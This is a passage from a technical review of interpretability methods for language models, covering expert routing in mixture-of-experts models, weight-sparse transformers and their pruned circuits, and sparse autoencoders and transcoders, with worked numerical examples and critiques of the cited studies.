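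Both figures should be compared with a baseline. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, and unused experts contribute zero, so any chosen expert that raises the target's score at all ranks in the top eight by contribution. Random routing would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time, more than the 80% reported for the control sentences. However, the router consistently chose the labeled expert for the matched sentences, and this contrast is still good evidence that the labels predict routing.

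Herbst and colleagues call this causal validation, but it measures attribution rather than the effect of an ablation. Removing the expert might change little if other experts compensate, or a great deal if later layers depend on its output. They do advise treating expert labels as tentative and testing them with ablations.

### What experts specialize in

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, often within one domain. Some researchers think that experts divide up broad subjects, such as biology or code, and others that they divide up kinds of tokens, but Herbst and colleagues consider both views incomplete. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the words each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. For the LaTeX expert, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to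 0.35 with 5,000.

Finer clusters almost always give somewhat higher scores, because merging clusters can hide a difference between two distributions but never create one. If an expert promotes only words about bees and its layer promotes all kinds of science words, the two look the same in a broad "science" cluster and different in finer ones. A sharp rise like that of the LaTeX expert is informative, but higher scores from finer clusters aren't by themselves evidence against broad specialists.

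*RouterInterp* (2026) calls routing highly polysemantic because the features most closely aligned with an expert often belong to unrelated concepts. It suggests that experts may group inputs that need similar processing, even if a person would see no connection between them. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), by contrast, claims that experts have fine-grained specializations that people can interpret. It summarizes each expert by the most frequent words in the descriptions of its associated sparse autoencoder units. This method can reveal a common theme but hide a second, unrelated one.

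*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that the router contributes little to expert specialization. A linear router gives similar scores to similar vectors, so any specialization comes from how the network has already arranged the router's inputs. Experts would then be about as hard to interpret as the residual stream. The paper reports that expert overlap between different models answering the same question was about 60%, no higher than for entirely different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated inputs activated nearly the same experts, especially in reasoning models. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) similarly describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves all domains.

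These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies measure different things. We can't infer how much each expert contributes from which experts process a token. An expert could receive many unrelated tokens but make a large contribution only inside LaTeX brackets. It would look polysemantic in a study of routing and specialized in a study of its strongest outputs. An auditor would need to know about both its large and small contributions, since the small ones may add up to a meaningful effect.

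Combinations of experts may be more specific than single experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues this for the sequence of experts that a token passes through. However, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight experts from 64 in just one layer, so each combination can be specific simply because it is rare, and there are far too many to label.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of router in models with 256 experts per layer. The tokens sent to each expert were about equally related in meaning with both routers, and the paper credits the training recipe, particularly an early phase in which only one expert was active per token.

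### MoE-X: sparse experts

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary mixtures of experts are hard to interpret because the activity inside each expert is dense and the router is trained only for performance. Their redesign, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts so that many units output exactly zero, and it sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active units.

Counting the active units directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights from each input coordinate to an expert's D units as draws from a normal distribution, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. A unit's weighted sum then also has a normal distribution, with

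mean = Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ and variance = Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ²

The expected number of active units is D · Φ(mean/standard deviation), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. An expert with a ratio of 0 should have half its units active, while one with a ratio of −1 should have only 16% active and so gets a higher score from the router. The correlation between the router's scores and the true number of active units was stronger than −0.95. A possible drawback is that the router also gives high scores to experts that barely respond to a token, though training should discourage choices that hurt predictions.

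The main test used models trained to predict the next character in records of chess games, because the board position is known exactly. *Coverage* is the best F1 score of any single unit for each board property, averaged over the properties. *Reconstruction* measures how well the board can be recovered from the units together. All models had the same number of active parameters. Monet and PEER use very many small experts, and Switch is a standard mixture of experts.

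| Model | Reconstruction | Coverage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.581 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

MoE-X is barely better than Switch on coverage. Both have 16,384 units in a layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense models, so the best-unit measure again gives the models with experts more chances to score well. The gain in reconstruction is larger and comes mostly from ReLU. Adding ReLU to the standard design raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router raised it to 0.840. With ReLU, an average of about 166 of the 4,096 units in the two chosen experts were non-zero, compared with about 4,091 with GELU.

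Widening a dense model may raise coverage as much as routing does. In a preliminary experiment on chess, a dense model with 8,192 hidden units per layer had a coverage of 0.53, higher than that of any model in the table. A model half as wide had a coverage of 0.356. Doubling the width seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two experiments may not be comparable.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on web text and used detection to score 1,000 units per model. They sampled active examples evenly from every tenth of the activation range, which avoids the bias toward strong activations. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one did better. On one collection of web text, perplexity was 19.4 for the small MoE-X, 18.4 for Switch and 22.8 for GPT-2, but MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million. At medium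 size, MoE-X had a slightly lower perplexity than Switch on the same collection, 14.8 compared with 15.4, so the design appears to reduce performance little relative to a standard mixture of experts.

### Very many small experts

Park and colleagues introduced Monet in 2025 to try to make whole experts monosemantic by using so many that each can be narrow. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the number of experts as comparable to a model's vocabulary size. *RouterInterp* cites Monet as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows.

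Scoring that many experts one by one would take too much computation. Designs of this kind therefore use *product keys*, which give each expert a pair of labels (i, j) and a score of aᵢ + bⱼ. With 1,000 values of a and 1,000 of b, a router can rank a million experts from 2,000 numbers. The saving has a price, because the scores are no longer independent:

(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) = (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

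Monet uses product keys, so if experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) both have routing scores of 10, the scores of (1, 2) and (2, 1) must average 10, even if neither expert is relevant to the input. Yang and colleagues suspect that this explains Monet's poor results on the chess test. PEER also uses product keys and did poorly, but no experiment isolated the cause. The chess test measures single units, whereas the claim about Monet concerns whole experts.

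Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduces each expert to a single unit and removes its nonlinear function. The layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ oᵢ (wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ and oᵢ are the unit's input and output weights, and the sum covers the eight units with the highest router scores gᵢ. Several such groups run in parallel. Once the gates are fixed, each group is a linear map built from at most eight patterns, so standard linear algebra applies. But the gates depend on x as well. If the router adds its two scores in the usual way, gᵢ is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, and each unit multiplies two such sums, as in a bilinear layer. The analysis as a linear map therefore holds only for one input at a time.

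This design doesn't seem to reduce performance. Schug compared it with dense layers, a standard mixture of experts and PEER, using models with up to 4 billion parameters, and reports competitive or better perplexity at all four computing budgets. Adding a nonlinear function to the units made predictions worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. However, the budgets are measured in arithmetic operations, and current hardware handles such sparse work less efficiently, so training times can differ even when budgets are equal.

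To study interpretability, Schug used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. He described each token by its list of gates and looked up the tokens with the most similar lists. For "dog" in "big dog named Max", the neighbors included other dogs, a bunny, kittens and a mouse. For "wore", even the nearest lists were far away, and their tokens had no obvious connection.

To test whether the gates affect what the model recalls, he took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gates for one noun with those for another. This shifted the predictions only moderately toward the other noun's adjective. The shift was larger when he replaced the gates at the noun than at the last word, and larger when he replaced them in all four layers than in any single layer.

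These tests concern combinations of units. The lists of gates for animals would still resemble one another even if the same unit took part in the combinations for animals, punctuation and colors. Schug gives no selectivity score for single units, and therefore has not yet shown that individual experts respond to one thing, even when each is as small as possible.

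## Removing most connections: sparse weights

The designs so far limit how many units are active at once, but an active unit can still read from and write to every position in the residual stream. A weight-sparse network fixes most of these connections at zero. This design is based on the hypothesis, found in the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), that units become polysemantic because dense connections let each one take part in many unrelated computations.

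### Why fewer connections might help

Suppose five MLP units use a feature that indicates whether a text is in French. If one position in the residual stream (a *channel*) carries this feature, the units need five connections to read it, one each. If the network spreads the feature over four channels, they need 20. When training limits the number of non-zero weights, the extra 15 leave the layer with fewer connections for other uses. Superposition also requires extra connections, because if French shares a channel with chess, a unit that needs only French must read further channels to cancel the chess signal.

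Sparse weights discourage a unit from mixing unrelated features but don't prevent it. A unit with only two input connections, one from a channel for French and one from a channel for chess, would still be polysemantic.

Sparse weights also differ from sparse activity, since a unit with two connections can be active on every token and a unit with thousands can be active on one token in a million. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights ensure that few features interact, provided that the network's units and channels are the features, but that condition is in doubt here.

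### Training with one weight in a thousand

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two weights out of 0.9, −0.4, 0.03 and −0.01, the result would be 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A weight at zero still gets updates, but it stays nonzero only if a single step moves it further from zero than the smallest kept weight. All the weights are kept at the start of training, and the share kept usually falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

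The limit applies to a whole matrix, so some units have more connections than others. The researchers can also widen a network without adding non-zero weights. Each unit then has fewer connections on average, but the extra units might reduce sharing even if every unit kept all its connections.

Gao and colleagues also imposed mild activation sparsity, using a top-K rule that lets a quarter of the values at each location be non-zero. They tested the effect of varying this share while holding the numbers of total and non-zero weights constant. Some activation sparsity gave a better combination of low loss and small circuits, but too much made it worse. Making the weights sparser also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer large values, so the two kinds of sparsity are hard to separate. A limit of one in four is loose compared with the Sparse Transformer's eight in 8,192, and probably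 doesn't explain the results by itself. But the test measured only loss and circuit size, so we can't tell from it how much each kind of sparsity contributes to the selectivity of units.

### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set, which calls for ".add", or a string, which calls for "+=".

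The goal for each task was to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit consists of *nodes* (MLP units, attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream) and *edges*, the non-zero weights between them. An algorithm learned an on/off switch for every node, balancing the task loss against the number of nodes left on. Mean ablation replaced the activation of each switched-off node with its average value. At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

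The study measures size mainly by the number of edges, and part of the reduction comes directly from making the weights sparse. Ten nodes that feed into ten others have 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps a dozen in a sparse one, even if the nodes are equally polysemantic in both.

Counting nodes avoids this problem. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes in a replication with two-layer models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks (matching a pronoun to a name, and choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names). On the third, predicting question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was more modest. The comparison is rough because the models had different numbers of non-zero weights, but it suggests that the effect is not just a result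 of counting edges.

### How the network closes a string

The clearest circuit decides which quote should close a string, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins with two units in the first MLP. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe one as responding to double quotes and the other to single quotes. The MLP writes two results to the residual stream:

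- A detector channel is positive on either kind of opening quote.
- A type channel is positive on an opening double quote and negative on an opening single quote.

An attention head then carries the type to the end of the string. In attention, every earlier token has a *key* and a *value*, and the current token has a *query*. The head multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values. This head uses the detector channel as its key and the type channel as its value.

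Suppose a string has an opening double quote between two other tokens. The three tokens have keys 0, 5 and 0 and values 0, 1 and 0, and the query is 1. The softmax gives the quote a weight of 0.99, so the head outputs 0.99 and the model closes the string with a double quote. If the opening quote is single, its value is −1, so the head outputs −0.99 and the model closes the string with a single quote.

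The two MLP units, the key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other inputs, so the labels might not hold outside the task. Gao and colleagues therefore examined the nodes on the whole training distribution. Only some of them had exactly one meaning there. Their example, which they say they hand-picked, is the channel that the head writes to. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They don't report what share of nodes had as clear a meaning. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

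### A prediction about long lists

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or, for a nested list, with "]]". One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages the detector's values and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A later head thresholds this average, so the model writes "]]" only if the average is high enough.

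The average depends on the number of brackets and the length of the text. The table shows the effect, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]" |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]" |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]" (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]" (wrong) |

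Gao and colleagues found both errors in practice. Even the unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its errors varied with the activation of the depth channel. Predicting a failure on new inputs is better evidence for an account of a circuit than a good score on the inputs used to find it. However, long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same method, or long lists may be hard for any small model, in which case the failure would be weaker evidence for this circuit.

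The depth channel also shows that a unit can have a clear meaning without being simply on or off. It takes one value outside lists, another in a flat list and a third in a nested list, so "inside a list" would be an incomplete label. The account of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP units, which have 1,217 connections between them. The researchers chose this circuit, the string circuit and one for tracking variables because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

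### Circuits that the network may not use

The pruning algorithm searches for any set of nodes that solves the task, and such a set may work differently from the full network. Drori tested this with a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods" with "when", and the same clause with a man's name with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task required about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The network had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the algorithm must have built the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

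Some nodes also behaved differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node was negative on female names in its pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. In another pruned circuit, a node was negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuits would be wrong for the full model.

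A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The full model must mostly use the first name, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these runs produced circuits that used only the second method, which fails almost completely when the genders match.

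Rescaling explains part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then scales up what remains, so a few small contributions can determine the output. When Drori fixed the LayerNorm scale at its value in the full model, much larger circuits were needed to reach the same task loss.

Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in these models, but suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post reported generally finding smaller circuits with mean ablation. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The criticism applies most directly to the 16-fold figure, which relies on pruning alone. The string and bracket circuits are better supported,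 because Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes with separate interventions and tested their explanation of the bracket circuit on the unpruned model.

### Do single weights have a meaning?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid circuits altogether and ask when a single weight matters. They set one MLP weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing them, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The rule is a small program, so it can be tested automatically in two ways:

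- *Recovery* is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule holds. It should be high.
- *Inverse* is the share that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule doesn't hold. It should be low.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.009, inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule holds on no more than half of all tokens.

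The second check adds little to the first. In the published examples, recovery and inverse nearly always add up to about 1, as they would if a weight's effect on one token didn't spread to others. Neither check penalizes a rule for being too broad. If a weight matters only on digits, a rule that covers digits and all punctuation still gets a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The only limit on breadth is that a rule can cover at most half the tokens, so the test measures a rule's recall much better than its precision.

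The study covered two sparse and two dense models. The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed. To pass in the last column, a weight's average score over ten new text samples had to reach 0.75 and be clearly above the level of an uninterpretable weight.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
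| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Even there, part of the gap may come from noise, because few weights in the dense models have a large effect on the loss and small effects are harder to measure reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the same order among weights with similar effects, though the dense models have few weights with large effects to compare. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order.

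The true shares could also be higher, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". But the claim that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation holds only if the zero weights are counted, since most of the non-zero weights failed the test.

The weights into a unit can each have a simple role without the unit having a single meaning. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a unit that responds to verbs of speech has 86 input weights. Some raise its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", and others lower it on "thought" and "believed". Both units look selective, but a unit with one input for chess, one for Portuguese and one for brackets would do just as well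 on a test of whether each weight has a simple role.

### Costs, and bridges to existing models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little time. Training also leaves many units dead. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the ability of leading models. Barez and colleagues still list scale and computation as unsolved problems in their 2026 survey.

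They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one trained alongside it. *Bridges* translate activations between the two models before each attention step and each MLP. Training rewarded accurate translation, and also rewarded matching the dense model's predictions when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

In a test with four-layer models, researchers gave the models a double-quoted string, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel for lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker. These two examples show that a clean channel in the sparse model can help identify a direction that affects the dense model's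 output. They don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, and the method doesn't make any unit in the dense model more selective.

An option that needs less training is to approximate each weight matrix of an existing model by a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, which creates a new set of units between A and B, each with few inputs and outputs. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, did this for GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a weight-sparse model of their own, which had about the same number of non-zero weights and nearly the same loss. The factorized model used 20.6 million tokens of text, including some fine-tuning, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. Circuits in the two models were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse model's circuits did little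 or no damage to its performance, so other parts of the network could evidently perform those tasks too.

This is weak evidence against much sparser models, because Yan and colleagues removed only about 68% of the weights and did not use activation sparsity. But it does suggest that removing a moderate share of connections is not enough to confine a behaviour to a few units. Factorizing did not guarantee selective units either. Of six prominent units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax and names. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming every such unit is monosemantic.

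## Adding sparse units after training: sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to examine a network that is already trained, whereas developers have to build competition, gates, experts or sparse weights into a network before or during training. An SAE rewrites the activations at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, as a sum of a few directions, one for each active latent.

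### Coding one vector

Let h be the list of activations. The encoder computes the latents z, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

There are usually many more latents than numbers in h, often 32 times as many. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The original design trains the autoencoder to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

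The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1 so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by rescaling.

Take an invented autoencoder with four latents for activations of only two numbers. The encoder measures how far h extends along each latent's direction and subtracts 0.6. With h = (2, −0.5), it gives:

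| Latent | Direction | Extent of h | Minus 0.6 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.4, so ĥ = (1.4, 0). The squared error is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. If λ is 1.2, the penalty is 1.68 and the loss is 2.29. Activations of 2 and 0.5 on the first and fourth latents would reconstruct h perfectly, but the penalty would raise the loss to 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. Training therefore favors the less accurate reconstruction because its loss is lower.

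If a feature of strength a lies along one latent's direction, the loss for an activation z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1.2, every active latent is therefore 0.6 too low. A feature of strength 2 loses 30% of its strength, one of strength 10 loses 6%, and any feature weaker than 0.6 disappears. The penalty λz is meant to remove weak activations, but it also reduces strong ones, a side effect called *shrinkage*.

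### Variants that avoid shrinkage

Barez and colleagues describe several designs that decide whether a latent fires without also reducing how strongly it fires.

A *gated SAE* uses one weighted sum to open (1) or close (0) a gate and another to set the strength. In the example, the gate could open for extents above 0.6 while the strength stays at 2. The reconstruction would then be (2, 0), with an error of only 0.25. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so designers train it with extra loss terms.

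A *JumpReLU SAE* computes only one sum per latent. Each latent learns a threshold τ and outputs its sum unchanged if the sum exceeds τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.6, the example again gives (2, 0). The jump at τ causes the same problem with gradients, which designers handle by treating the jump as if it had a slope during training.

A *TopK SAE* replaces the penalty with a top-K rule, which doesn't shrink the latents that stay active. But every token then gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a difficult technical term. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest activations across the whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that the latents for one text don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

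Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstructions at equal sparsity, though it needs the most tuning. They warn that part of any gain over the original design comes from avoiding shrinkage, and that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

### What the early autoencoders found

Representing data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary is a decades-old idea. Older methods searched for the best combination separately for each input, which takes too long for a language model's activations. An SAE's encoder estimates the combination in one step.

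*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied the method to small language models. Some latents responded to recognizable things, such as DNA sequences and legal terminology, and latents generally looked more monosemantic than the models' own units. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. By then researchers had extracted millions of latents and shown that changing some of them changed a model's behavior.

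This work established that readable latents exist in large models and that some of them affect the output. It was much less clear whether the set of latents was complete, or whether the latents corresponded to units the network itself uses.

### Splitting and absorption

The latents an autoencoder learns depend on how many the designer allows. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a small autoencoder has one latent for "bank", while a larger one has separate latents for investment banks and river banks. This is called *feature splitting*. The split is helpful here, but the larger autoencoder might instead learn several latents that respond to the word "bank" in any context. We can't determine from either autoencoder's width whether the network itself has one feature or two.

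*Feature absorption* is more troublesome because a latent that seems to track a feature fails to activate on some inputs that have it. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate latent for that word activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, separate latents have activations of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ.

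The "starts with S" latent might then be active only on words that start with S but still miss some of the most common ones. The examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal these gaps. One way to find them is to train a probe for the same property and look for words where the probe detects the property but the latent is inactive.

### The part that latents leave out

An SAE divides each activation vector h into a reconstruction from the latents, ĥ, and a remainder, h − ĥ. In the first example, the remainder is (0.6, −0.5). Researchers usually summarize its size over many inputs by the *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A value of 0.85 means that the latents don't account for 15% of the variance.

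That 15% could matter a great deal or hardly at all. An autoencoder can leave out a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 with very little increase in average error, even if it is the one feature an investigator needs. Researchers therefore also run the network with ĥ in place of h and measure how much worse its predictions become. When they trace circuits, they often add the remainder back as a correction, so that the calculation matches the real model exactly on the text they are studying. The correction is unlabeled, and its effect within the network remains unexplained.

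### Transcoders and the network's own computation

An SAE on an MLP's output describes the result of a computation but not how the MLP produced it. A transcoder has the same structure, but receives the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the loss is

‖MLP(x) − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

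where z and ĥ are computed as before, but from x.

Transcoders let researchers read connections between latents from the weights. If an earlier latent has an activation of 3, and its output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with a later latent's input weights, it directly adds 1.5 to the later latent's sum. The dot product stays the same across texts, so only the activation changes this contribution. With SAEs, the original MLP lies between the two latents, and its nonlinear function makes the strength of the connection depend on the text. However, a transcoder's weights describe the original network only as well as the transcoder imitates it.

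Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random latents of each kind from the language model Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was. They found a pattern in the strongest examples of 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference too small to matter. Of those, 16 SAE latents but only 6 transcoder latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

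### A test with known units

SAEs are based on the assumption that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from a fixed set. This is exactly true of the MLP's output in the Sparse Transformer, because only eight of the 8,192 units in a layer are active on a token. The units are also known, so researchers can check whether an SAE's latents match them.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each real unit, they took the latent whose direction had the highest cosine with the unit's output vector, then averaged these cosines across units. The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, out of a possible 1. Yet the normalized error in reconstructing the output was only 3.8% for the SAE and 1% for the transcoder.

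By chance, the best match for any given vector among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was far from recovering the units. Its average score could come from partial matches to every unit or close matches to a few. If it had matched 30% of the units exactly and the rest at chance level, the score would be about 0.47. By the same calculation, the transcoder's score could come from matching about 62% of the units exactly.

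The result held when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents and tried two other kinds of sparsity, with three training runs for each. The SAE's score stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder's was always at least 1.5 times as high. They conclude that imitating a computation identifies its units better than reconstructing its output does.

It is less certain that transcoders would have the same advantage in ordinary models. With eight active latents, a transcoder can copy the Sparse Transformer's MLP exactly, including its weights, so the true units are a perfect solution to its training task. They may not be a perfect solution to the SAE's task. The SAE's decoder could hold the right directions, but its encoder would have to infer which eight units were active from their summed output alone, and one weighted sum per latent may not be enough for that. Changing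 the number of active latents removes the transcoder's exact match, but it is still a wide, sparse layer imitating another wide, sparse layer, and the MLPs of most language models are very different from such a layer.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not identify the units

Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same data equally well. Suppose two units write to the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), always fire together, and have activations between 1 and 2. An autoencoder could instead learn one latent along (2, 1) and another along (1, 2). When both units have an activation of 1.5, the output is (1.5, 1.5), which is half of (2, 1) plus half of (1, 2). Every other output is also a weighted sum of these two directions, so the autoencoder reconstructs the data without error and never needs more than two active latents.

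An L1 penalty favors the wrong directions here, because their activations add up to only 2.24 once the directions are scaled to length 1, compared with 3 for the true directions. If each unit sometimes fired alone, the wrong latents could no longer reconstruct the data exactly, so the data must contain enough different combinations to distinguish the true directions from the wrong ones. Barez and colleagues add that a sparse solution is unique when the true directions are close to perpendicular, and that this is unlikely in language models.

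Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three of the Sparse Transformer's researchers, tested the problem on a larger scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active.

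When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Designs that explain the same variance can therefore recover very different numbers of features. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Training on average error would be expected to favor these features, because the most common tenth accounted for about 63% of all feature activity.

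The test is hard because 3,200 directions share 100 dimensions. By estimate, about 50 absent features would each overlap with a typical input by more than the strength of a typical present feature. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions can still be learned. The test's features were also independent of one another, unlike features in real text, whose dependence could make recovery even harder.

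One response is to change the network to suit the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE while keeping the latents' directions nearly perpendicular. The model's activations then have a unique description in terms of the latents, but the model being studied is no longer the original one.

### Random networks and random latents

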